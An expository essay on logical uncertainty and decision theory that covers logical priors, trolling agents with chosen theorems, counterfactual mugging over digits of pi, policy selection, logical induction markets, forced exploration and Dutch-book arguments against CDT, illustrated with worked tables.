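An agent with limited deduction can approximate a distribution over complete theories with the method that Soares and Fallenstein suggest in their agenda. When the agent finds a contradiction in an assignment of truth values, it discards that assignment and divides its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the agent considers three sentences about M and gives all eight assignments the same weight, because it has not yet noticed how the sentences are related. In its first round of deduction, it proves that if 49 divides M, then 7 does too. In its second round, it proves that if 7 divides M, then M is not prime, since M is larger than 7.

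| "49 divides M" | "7 divides M" | "M is prime" | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| True | True | False | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| True | False | True | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | False | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | True | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| False | True | False | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| False | False | True | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
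| False | False | False | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The probability of "49 divides M" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/4. The probability of "7 divides M" rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then falls back to 1/2, while that of "M is prime" stays at 1/2 and then falls to 1/4. If the agent then finds by division that 7 doesn't divide M, only the last two rows remain.

If the sentences are about the agent's own options, a proof that it will cooperate removes every row where it defects.

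The table also doubles in size with each new sentence, so thirty sentences need more than a billion rows. Demski's estimates avoid this by sampling. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a different prior and an algorithm meant to be practical enough to run. MIRI's *New report* (2014) on his work describes the main difficulty as relaxing the demand for consistency without losing the ability to draw useful conclusions and learn correctly from evidence. Soares and Fallenstein do not think either Demski's prior or Christiano's is fully satisfactory, partly because it is not yet clear which properties a prior should have or which combinations are possible.

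*On Learning to Prove* (2019) spreads belief over Hintikka's mutually exclusive descriptions of how things might be. Each description nests "every" and "some" only to a limited depth. Logically equivalent sentences can receive different probabilities, so the agent need not be logically omniscient. However, the memory required grows faster than exponentially with the depth.

Even if an agent's probabilities converge to a coherent distribution, they may be poor before then. After the second round of deduction, the agent gives "M is prime" a probability of 1/4, but only about one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime. Yuan thinks it reasonable to use that kind of frequency before testing a number, but nothing in the two rounds leads the agent to it.

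Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, object that approaches that aim only at convergence allow any probability until the agent has settled the question, when the probability must reach 0 or 1. Their example is a power of 3 so large that its first digit will probably never be known. Writing it as a tower of exponents would take more than seven trillion 3s. About 30 per cent of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so without further information, 30 per cent seems the right probability that this one does. An approach that aims only at convergence could give any other number instead.

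Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm looks for a simple class of similar sentences and uses the proportion that turned out to be true as the probability. Before relying on a class, it checks whether some part of the class has a clearly different proportion. They prove that this gives the right probabilities in a wide range of cases. But the algorithm isn't designed to become coherent in the limit. A later method, logical induction, combines coherence in the limit with this kind of pattern-finding.

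### Misleading an agent with true theorems

So far the agent has found its own proofs, but *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers what happens if somebody else chooses which theorems it learns. The agent's probabilities are computable and respect the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not", and it gives no theorem a probability of zero. It updates on each theorem it learns by ordinary conditioning. Someone who shows it only valid proofs can push its confidence in an undecided sentence up or down as far as they like.

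Let X be a sentence with a probability of 0.5. The troll first looks for a theorem Y that the agent doesn't yet recognise and whose probability given X is at most 0.5. Such a theorem must exist, because if the agent gave every theorem a probability above 0.5 given X, it would give every sentence that PA refutes a probability below 0.5 given X. One could then use these probabilities to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

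Now suppose that the probability of Y given X is exactly 0.5. The troll proves "if X, then Y", which is a theorem because Y is. The update goes as follows:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| X and not Y | 0.25 | 0 |
| Not X | 0.5 | 2/3 |

X has lost half its weight and "not X" has lost none, so the odds on X have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. The troll can repeat this with another such theorem. After ten rounds, the odds are at most 1:1,024. To raise the odds on X again, the troll does the same to "not X", and it can alternate between the two forever if PA neither proves nor disproves X.

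The post compares this with the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses an assumption about infinite sets called the axiom of choice, so someone who learns of the paradox may come to doubt the axiom. This is reasonable if they simply came across the theorem, but less so if somebody searched for the axiom's strangest consequences and ignored those of its negation.

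A troll can make an agent very confident even of a sentence that PA will later refute, not just one that PA leaves open. An agent might also mislead itself, without a troll, by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order. The post reports a suggestion that the agent is wrong to ignore how the theorems were selected. Similarly, someone who is shown a series of red balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the person showing them is choosing at random.

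*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior, found by Eisenstat, that takes the order of the theorems into account. It resembles Demski's process, but it checks only for contradictions that a truth table would reveal, and a program can always complete this check. The main change is that the agent interprets the random sequence as the order in which it will learn things. If the tenth sentence that somebody proves to the agent is T, the agent conditions on "the tenth sentence in the sequence is T", not merely on "T is true".

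This blocks the trick. When the troll announces "if X, then Y", the agent fixes that sentence as the latest entry and supposes the random drawing continues from there. The next sentence drawn could be X, so as long as the announcements haven't settled X, its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing X on a single draw. In the same way, it can't rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not X". If each has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn, the probability of X stays between 0.001 and 0.999.

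The probabilities also converge. Some finite set of sentences containing X has enough probability that the process will almost certainly draw X or rule it out before it draws anything outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign true or false to the sentences in this set, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out any more of these assignments. From then on, the probability of X hardly changes. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If they include every theorem of PA, the limit is a distribution over complete theories that extend PA.

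Those bounds also apply to true sentences that PA can't prove. Suppose the agent hears all of PA's theorems and nothing else. For each number, it eventually learns that the number doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in PA. But the announcements never rule out "PA is inconsistent", so the agent's confidence that PA is consistent stays below a fixed limit. Eisenstat's prior therefore fails Gaifman's condition on the same sentence as Demski's. The proof about S shows that any computably approximable prior that is certain of PA fails the condition on some sentence.

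## Can conditioning on a false statement answer a counterpossible question?

An agent that has probabilities for mathematical sentences can try to answer a counterpossible question by conditioning. To find out whether C would be true if A were true, it calculates:

P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

If the probabilities come from a distribution over complete theories, the agent discards every theory that doesn't contain A and computes the share of the remaining probability held by theories that contain C. All these theories are consistent, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply. The agent also doesn't need a graph or a ranking of impossible worlds.

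### Suppositions that PA does not refute

Conditioning works for some false statements. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is presumably false, but some complete theories that extend PA contain it. Suppose the agent assigns these theories 1 per cent of its total weight. When it conditions on the statement, their share rises to 100 per cent. The agent then concludes that a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and stops when it finds one would stop. It also concludes that a program that adds 2 and 3 would still return 5.

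These answers seem sensible, but the supposition is strange. The agent is now certain that the search would stop. But for any number of steps one could name, PA proves that the search doesn't stop by then, so the agent is certain of that too. Someone who wonders what would happen if PA were inconsistent is probably imagining that a mathematician finds a contradiction of some particular length, and the agent has ruled out every length.

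The weights are important. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* considers a rule that omits them and scores each complete theory by how nearly consistent it is. B counts as a consequence of A if the best theory containing both A and B has as good a score as the best theory containing A. Under this rule, both "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" are consequences of PA's axioms, because each belongs to some consistent theory that contains the axioms. By contrast, an agent that conditions on the axioms gives the two statements probabilities that add up to 1.

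Conditioning fails for the suppositions that matter most in decision theory. "The sum program returns 7" has probability 0, so the formula for conditional probability divides 0 by 0. The same happens for every action that an ordinary deterministic agent doesn't take. Slepnev's agent is an exception, because PA can't prove that it won't take those actions. For other agents, one could stipulate a value for the conditional probability, but no theory in the distribution contains the supposition, so the distribution gives no basis for choosing that value.

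One could also make the agent less certain of PA. The workshop notes describe a distribution that starts with no axioms and gives some weight to every consistent theory with finitely many axioms. Without the axioms of arithmetic, "plus" could mean anything, so "the sum program returns 7" is consistent and has positive probability.

An agent that conditions on this output has to give up an axiom. Suppose the proof that the program returns 5 uses three axioms. The agent gives each an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, and thinks any failure is equally likely to produce a 7. If it then supposes that the program returns 7, each axiom's chance of being false rises to about one in three. If it had started with a 10 per cent doubt about the first axiom, that axiom's chance of being false would rise to about 85 per cent. After conditioning, the agent therefore most doubts the axiom it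 already trusted least. That is a good way to look for an error in a proof, but it's hard to see why an agent's doubts about arithmetic should determine what would happen if it defected.

### Four pairs of moves

A deductively limited agent is in a better position, because it can give weight to possibilities it hasn't yet refuted. Suppose it is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It has the code of both programs but hasn't worked out what they return or noticed that they are identical. It starts with equal weight on the four pairs of moves and, as Soares and Fallenstein suggest, discards any pair it finds contradictory.

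| Agent | Copy | Agent's payoff | At the start | After noticing that the programs are identical | After computing its own move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

At the start, the expected payoff is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 if the agent cooperates and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 if it defects. Once it notices that the programs are identical, it discards the two pairs in which the moves differ. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1. If it then computes its own output and finds that it cooperates, cooperating is still worth 2, but no pairs remain in which it defects, so the value of defecting is undefined.

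In the middle stage, the agent only has to prove that the two programs are the same to get the same answer as FDT, without anyone having to draw an arrow. Conditioning also settles the earlier example of the two programs that test whether N is prime. A reasoner that hasn't yet tested N treats the agent's defection as a sign that the stranger defects too.

### The answer depends on when one asks

The agent in the table would defect if it had to act at the start and cooperate if it had to act in the middle. By the end, it can't compare its options. The middle is the right time to ask, but we know this only because we can see what the agent hasn't deduced yet. At the start, the agent doesn't know it is missing a connection between the programs. It could keep deducing in case there is one, but it might then compute its own move and lose an option.

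The order of the deductions also matters. Once the agent has made both, it is left with the first row of the table, whichever it made first. But if it computes its own move before it notices that the programs are identical, it rules out defection when it doesn't yet know the copy's move, so it never gets to compare 2 with 1.

An agent can also do badly by working out the other party's move too soon. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has much more computing time than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can still accurately predict what the agent will do. The agent has enough time to run all of the predictor's calculation.

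If the agent has deduced only that the predictor is accurate, it expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. If it runs the predictor's calculation before choosing, it learns whether the opaque box is full, and in either case taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A predictor that predicts this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, which is less than it would have received if it had lacked the computing power to run the calculation.

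The workshop notes propose a different kind of conditional probability, which can be defined even for actions the agent has proved it won't take. The agent samples valid proofs at random instead of theories, with short proofs more likely. It looks only at proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, it gets u". The probability of a payoff, given a, is the share of these proofs that end in that payoff. Suppose each extra line makes a proof half as likely. If the proof of a real consequence takes 10 lines and the proof of a spurious one takes 30, the real one is about a million times as likely.

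This definition depends on short proofs being the trustworthy ones, so Eisenstat's counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture also applies to it. Every sampled proof about action 1 would give the wrong payoff, 0, and the agent would be certain of that payoff.

### What the action would be evidence of

The agent loses an option only when the option's probability reaches 0. A designer could prevent this by keeping the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, and some learning agents take random actions partly for this reason. Soares and Fallenstein consider this solution unsatisfactory because the agent may draw the wrong conclusions from an unlikely action. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it.

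For example, suppose the inferior action is worth 5 and the best one 10. A cosmic ray has a one in a million chance of striking the agent's memory and making it take the best action. An agent that had been struck would give up 8 in value to have itself reset, because it could no longer rely on its own reasoning. If the agent conditions on taking the best action, it is certain that it has been struck, so it values that action at 10 − 8 = 2. It values the inferior action at 5, so it takes that one.

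The conditional probability is correct as a prediction, since anyone who saw this agent take the best action should conclude that a cosmic ray had struck it. But choosing the best action wouldn't cause a cosmic ray to strike, and the agent would have got 10. Better shielding wouldn't help, because however rare the rays are, they remain the only explanation for the best action. The agent's belief is also self-confirming, because it stops the agent from ever choosing the best action, so only a cosmic ray can produce that action.

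A cosmic ray can also distort the choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent has worked out that it cooperates, but sees a one in a million chance that a ray will strike its machine and make it defect. The ray would miss the copy, which runs on a different machine. So if the agent conditions on defecting, it expects the copy to cooperate, and defecting is worth 3 and looks better than cooperating. If the agent defects for this reason, so does the copy, and each gets 1. Now suppose the agent's small doubt is instead about whether it miscalculated the output of the program they share. If it conditions on defecting, it expects the copy to defect too, so the value of defecting falls from 3 to 1 only because the doubt has a different source.

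Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case where the misleading evidence isn't rare. A stock-trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal will happen. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that the agent will refuse. The message explains all this.

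Suppose the agent receives the message and then conditions on each option. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

The agent does better if it chooses a policy before any message arrives. If its policy is to pay, it receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is $100.2 million (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150). If its policy is to refuse, its expected loss is $0.6 million (0.004 × 150). The chance of a scandal is 0.4 per cent under both policies. So the agent can still use conditional probabilities, as long as it calculates them from the beliefs it held before the message arrived.

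### A mugging over a digit of pi

Going back to earlier beliefs is harder to justify when the agent has since learned some mathematics. The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which was originally about a coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of pi. In one version, a reliable predictor tells the agent that it has calculated the millionth decimal digit:

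- If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100.
- If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd.

The digit is odd, so the predictor asks for $100. The agent checks the digit and finds that the predictor is right.

Before it calculated the digit, the agent would have given "odd" and "even" a probability of 0.5 each. Under those beliefs, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The $10,000 depends on the digit being even, which the agent now gives probability 0, so under its present beliefs paying costs $100 and gains nothing. An agent that pays must therefore give weight to a possibility that it has refuted.

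A coin toss might at least have gone the other way. The discussion of *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* represents the coin version as two worlds, one in which the agent decides whether to pay and one in which the predictor does, and stipulates that the agent cares about both equally. The millionth digit is not even in any possible world, so it is less clear why an agent should care about what happens in a world where it is.

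*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for caring. Suppose an agent that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will face the mugging. All that matters is whether the successor pays when asked. Choosing one that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other. An agent willing to bet on digits of pi should accept, so it writes a successor that pays. The workshop notes conclude that a capable agent that refuses to pay is in a sense inconsistent, because a less capable version of itself would have designed it to pay.

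But the less capable agent accepted the bet because it didn't know the digit, and its successor does. Someone who thinks that agents should act on everything they know can agree that the first agent wrote the right program for its own purposes, and still say that the successor wastes $100. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case where paying seems even stranger. A week after a mugging based on a coin toss, the predictor comes back and asks for the money again, based on the same toss. The calculation hasn't changed, since the agent's original beliefs still give each side of the coin a probability of 0.5. If the predictor came back every week for a year, the agent would pay $5,200 over a toss whose result it had known since the first visit.

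The predictor also faces a counterpossible. If the digit is even, the predictor has to decide what the agent would have done had the digit been odd. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that there may be no answer, because an agent that checked the digit would have found that it was even. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that the predictor could replace any test in the agent's code for whether the digit is odd with the answer "yes", then see whether the altered program pays.

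Altering the code is easy if the test is a separate line. It is much harder if the programmer has obscured the test, or if the whole program relies on the fact in question. A commenter asks how the predictor would alter the code if the mugging were about whether 1 is even, and argues that the result is more or less arbitrary because it depends on how the predictor's own program makes the change. The predictor could instead run the agent's program unaltered and falsely tell it that the digit is odd, but an agent that checks would discover the lie.

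### How early is early enough?

An agent that simply kept its old beliefs would treat an ordinary bet on the millionth digit as a coin toss, when it could calculate the digit and bet only if it was going to win. In the workshop notes, the agent therefore uses its early beliefs to choose a program to run instead of an action. The best program pays in the mugging but calculates the digit before an ordinary bet.

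*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses the same idea. The agent deduces for a short time, then uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to use the beliefs the agent will have after deducing for longer. The agent pays in the mugging if calculating the digit takes longer than the first period. It takes one box in Agent Simulates Predictor if the first period is short enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent chose. It also refuses to pay the researcher who writes about the scandal.

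It is hard to decide how long the first period should be. If it is too long, the agent calculates the digit before choosing a policy, and then refuses to pay. With a shorter period, the agent chooses its policy before it can calculate even easier digits, but it then has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously. To pay in a mugging about whether 1 is even, it would have to choose its policy before it knew the most elementary arithmetic. The agent's beliefs at that stage would be a poor guide to choosing any policy. For example, it might not yet expect a proof that two programs are identical to tell it anything about what they return, so it would see no point in cooperating whenever it finds such a proof.

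In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent should choose its policy after its beliefs have become reasonably sensible but before it learns whatever it would be better off ignoring. The post calls this method "a dirty trick" and has no principled way to find the right moment, which differs from problem to problem. A commenter warns that an agent that chooses too early may give up control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that chooses too late may miss chances to cooperate. The discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that an agent should never update if it only wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs, but suggests that such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they could never escape from bad initial beliefs.

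The method fails on Troll Bridge however long the first period is. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, as the agent gets more time for both periods. Eventually the first period is long enough for the agent to find the proof that crossing is bad, and from then on its policy is not to cross.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues more generally that an agent can analyze a decision problem at many levels of deduction, and that each level gives its own account of how the outcome depends on the agent's choice. Some of these accounts have most of the properties we want from a counterfactual, but the post identifies nothing that marks any one of them as correct.

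## Can an agent learn its counterfactuals as conditional probabilities?

An agent that faces the same kind of decision many times could learn from experience what each option tends to lead to, and compare the options using the resulting conditional probabilities. For this it needs probabilities that respond to proofs as well as to experience. Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, provides such probabilities.

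### Beliefs as prices

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Coherent agents never accept one, but an agent with limited deduction can't meet this standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bookmaker who knows just one logical fact that the agent doesn't can make a Dutch book against it. An agent would therefore have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book.

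Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask for less. They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a sentence a probability of 0.3, it must buy and sell shares in it at 30 cents. The market works like this:

- Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters.
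- Each day, the agent sets a price for every sentence.
- Traders place orders. A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares to buy or sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.
- A trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of marking sentences true or false that fits the list so far. Only contradictions that a truth table would reveal rule out a marking.

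A trader exploits the market if its possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. This means the trader can gain without limit while risking only a fixed sum. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list, the trader gains 50 cents every day, so these prices violate the criterion. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y, and the agent sells X at 20 cents and Y at 30 cents. Together, ten shares of each cost $5. Once "X or Y" is on the list, they are worth at least $10 under every remaining marking.

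Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. The program lists the efficient traders and combines their orders into those of one large trader, which includes more of them each day. It then looks for prices at which the large trader would neither buy nor sell. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying when its price is below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

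### What the prices learn

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat this forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent, so they form a probability distribution over complete theories that extend PA.

Demski's prior also has a computable approximation that becomes coherent in the limit. The main advantage of logical induction is that its probabilities become reasonable before the limit. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. For large enough n, the agent is confident by day n that the nth run will output 0, 1 or 2, even if that run won't finish for centuries. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these sentences at low prices and profit as the runs finished. Garrabrant and colleagues compare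 the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. If no efficient trader can predict certain remote digits of pi, the agent learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and no program can compute how long that is.

The agent can condition on any sentence that PA never refutes, because the sentence's price doesn't fall towards zero. Suppose it did. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving its limit each time. It would spend at most $1 in total and collect an unlimited number of shares. Since some marking always makes the sentence true, the trader's possible gains would have no upper limit. So the limiting price must be above zero.

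Garrabrant and colleagues show that prices conditioned on a sentence A with the usual formula meet the criterion for the list of theorems with A added. An agent that supposes an undecidable sentence therefore keeps learning patterns under that supposition.

If PA refutes A, the guarantee is vacuous. The list with A added eventually rules out every marking, which leaves no values for calculating a trader's gains. No trader can then exploit the market, so the criterion accepts every conditional price, just as vacuists count every counterpossible as true.

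Garrabrant and colleagues list counterpossible questions among their open problems. Their example, Fermat's Last Theorem, is like P = NP. Before the proof in 1994, a mathematician would have said that if the theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves, and this still seems the right answer. They expect the agent to give reasonable answers before it has a proof, because it still has to take seriously the possibility that the theorem is false. They have not proved this.

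They also say that their algorithm does not make decisions, not even about which sentences to think about. There is no obvious way to make it concentrate on one conjecture. So an agent built on logical induction needs a separate rule for making decisions.

### An agent that never finds out

The obvious rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, using the day's prices as probabilities. The list can include observations as well as theorems, so the agent can also learn about its surroundings.

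Suppose such an agent must press one of two buttons every day. The left button pays $5 and the right button pays $10, but the machine's code is too long to analyse, so the agent learns a day's payoff only after pressing. It starts out with the right expectation for the left button and too low an expectation for the right one. It therefore presses left, and goes on doing so. As it learns this about itself, the price of "the agent presses right today" falls towards zero. Here are two sets of prices it might have on some later day:

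| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Presses right and gets $10" | $0.00002 | $0.00008 |
| "Presses right and gets $0" | $0.00008 | $0.00002 |
| Expected payoff, given that it presses right | $2 | $8 |

The agent presses left with the first set and right with the second, although no price differs between the two sets by even a hundredth of a cent.

A trader that knows what the right button pays can't easily correct the first set. It could bet that the button pays $10 if the agent presses it, but the agent presses left, so the bet is cancelled and the trader gets its money back. It could also sell shares in "presses right and gets $0" every day, since they always turn out worthless. But if the price falls fast enough, for instance by half each day, the sales together bring in less than some fixed sum. The trader can't keep selling larger numbers of shares, because until the day's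 result is known the agent might press right, and the trader's possible losses would have no limit. So the criterion allows the agent to press the worse button forever.

The result resembles the five-and-ten problem, but it arises because the agent has no evidence about the button it doesn't press. It doesn't depend on Löb's theorem or a spurious proof.

### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the agent experiment. Suppose that on 1 day in 100, chosen at random, a device takes over and presses either button with equal probability. The agent then presses right about once every 200 days even if it never chooses to. A trader who bets that pressing right pays $10 wins each time this happens, so the conditional expectation has to rise to $10. From then on the agent presses right except when the device presses left, and earns an average of 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 5 = $9.975 a day.

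The traders must not be able to tell in advance when the device will take over. Otherwise, the prices could be right on those days and remain wrong on all the others. The device can decide when to take over by using a coin flip or a calculation that no trader can finish in time.

If one of the buttons would destroy the world, an agent that explores forever would eventually press it, as Demski observes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*.

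It also changes what the agent learns. If the agent takes an action only when the device forces it to, it learns the results of forced actions, which may differ from the results of choosing the same action itself. If the right button paid $10 when the agent chose it and nothing when the device pressed it, the agent would keep choosing left forever. In one version of Troll Bridge, the troll similarly punishes random crossings.

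In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, exploration distorts the choice in the same way as a cosmic ray that strikes only one machine. Suppose each player has its own device, which takes over on 1 per cent of rounds and picks a move at random. If the agent predicts that both players will cooperate when the devices don't take over, it expects a payoff of 2.99 from defecting and 1.99 from cooperating, so it defects and the prediction fails. If it predicts that both will defect, it expects 1.01 from defecting and 0.01 from cooperating, so it defects and the prediction comes true.

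Demski prefers agents that explore only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the right button pays $10 and otherwise expects it to pay nothing, and it will face the machine for 1,000 days. Trying the button once costs $4.50 on average, but a 5 per cent chance of an extra $5 on each of the other 999 days is worth about $250. An agent that reasons like this tries the button, but it avoids any button it thinks might be fatal, so it may never learn that such a button is safer than it thought. Demski hopes to prove that these agents learn enough if they are confident that no action leads to a catastrophe, but he presents this as a research problem.

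### Bets against a divided agent

An agent could also keep its counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones, as CDT does and as FDT does when it uses a graph. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski argues that the two kinds of expectation must agree, because otherwise a bookmaker can lead the agent into a sure loss.

His first example is Death in Damascus. The agent thinks it equally likely to stay or flee, and Death will be wherever it goes. If it intervenes on its action, Death's location stays fixed, so either choice seems to give it a 50 per cent chance of survival. But conditional on either choice, it is certain to die. The bookmaker makes two offers:

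1. As part of its choice, the agent may pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. By its counterfactual expectations, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Immediately after it has acted, it may take 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. It is no longer choosing, so it uses its ordinary probabilities. It is now certain that it will die, so it accepts.

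The two payments of 3 cancel out, and the agent has lost 0.5 whatever happens.

Demski later revised the argument so that the first bet comes before the decision and the second during it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor shows how this works. Suppose the agent gives taking one box a probability of 0.5. If it intervenes on its action, the opaque box is full with probability 0.5, so taking one box is worth $500,000. Conditional on taking one box, it expects $1,000,000. The bookmaker then proceeds as follows:

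1. Just before the decision, he offers a ticket for 20 cents. If the agent takes one box, the ticket pays $1 if the box is full and costs its holder $1 if it is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the ticket is void. By the agent's ordinary probabilities, the ticket is worth 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents, so it buys.
2. During the decision, he offers to buy the ticket back for 10 cents. When the agent considers taking one box, its counterfactual expectations make the ticket worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1 = $0. When it considers taking both, the ticket is void. Either way, it prefers to sell.

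The agent is 10 cents poorer and has nothing to show for it. The method works for any action a whose counterfactual expectation C(a) differs from its conditional expectation E(a). Before the decision, a suitable ticket is worth

P(a) × |E(a) − C(a)|,

and during the decision it is worth nothing. The bookmaker needs only these three numbers, which the agent knows too. He doesn't need to know what it will do. Nor can the agent say that it changed its mind because of something it learned, since it would sell whichever action it was considering.

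### Testing the argument

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- Just before the decision, the agent gives the action a positive probability.
- The agent values bets by its ordinary probabilities before it decides and by its counterfactual expectations while it decides.
- The bets leave the rest of the problem as it was, including how likely each action is.

The third is often reasonable if the bets are small, but an early objection to *Dutch-Booking CDT* shows how it can fail. An agent slightly prefers the left path, so if it took the right path, that would be a sign that a cosmic ray had struck it. The objector first tried to exploit this with a bet that pays 12 if the agent takes the right path without being struck. That bet made the right path better, so taking it was no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski replied with bets whose expected gains are about a millionth of a unit,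 too small to change which path is better. He admits that the revised argument stipulates that the bets change nothing else, as traditional Dutch book arguments do.

The second assumption seems to ignore foresight, but the bookmaker can get the agent in Newcomb's problem to pay 20 cents for the ticket even if the agent knows it will sell it for 10 cents. The bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first, as Demski has it do in the Damascus example. During the decision, it offers 10 cents for such a ticket even if the agent has to issue the ticket itself. The agent foresees that it will accept, and that this will cost it $1 if it takes one box. Beforehand, it therefore expects to lose 40 cents if it has no ticket to hand over, but only 10 cents if it buys one first, so it buys one. Foresight would protect the agent only if it could also bind itself to refuse the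 later offer.

The first assumption is the most important. A causal decision theorist can say that an agent following CDT knows it will take both boxes, so it gives taking one box a probability of zero and the ticket is worthless from the start. Even if that probability were 1 per cent, a comparable ticket would be worth only about 2 cents.

Demski replies that most real agents aren't certain what they will do, especially if they have limited deduction, and that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including those unsure whether they will follow it. CDT's defenders themselves rely on the smoking lesion problem, although it is hard to see how an agent that follows CDT or EDT could be in that situation.

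Forced exploration can also guarantee a positive probability, but this weakens the argument. Suppose the agent takes one box only when a device forces it to. It chooses to take both boxes and sell the ticket, which is a good deal because the ticket is void whenever that choice goes through. When the device intervenes, the agent still has the ticket and may collect on it, so it doesn't face a sure loss. Demski accepts this, but objects that CDT still recommends selling the ticket in the case where the agent takes one box. This objection concerns CDT's advice for an action the agent didn't choose, which is much less damaging than a loss. The argument is strongest in cases like Death in Damascus, where an agent that follows CDT may really be undecided until it acts.

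A limited agent has a further reason to treat rare actions differently. Logical induction allows an agent to lose money to traders as long as its total losses stay bounded. By the same standard, an agent could keep a difference between its two kinds of expectation if the action became rare quickly enough to keep those losses bounded. Demski expects the two to converge only for actions whose probability stays above some fixed level, and perhaps for some rarer ones. The agent with two buttons avoided correction in the same way. So the argument constrains an agent's beliefs about actions it might well take, but barely constrains its beliefs about actions it is nearly certain to avoid, which raise the hardest counterpossible questions.

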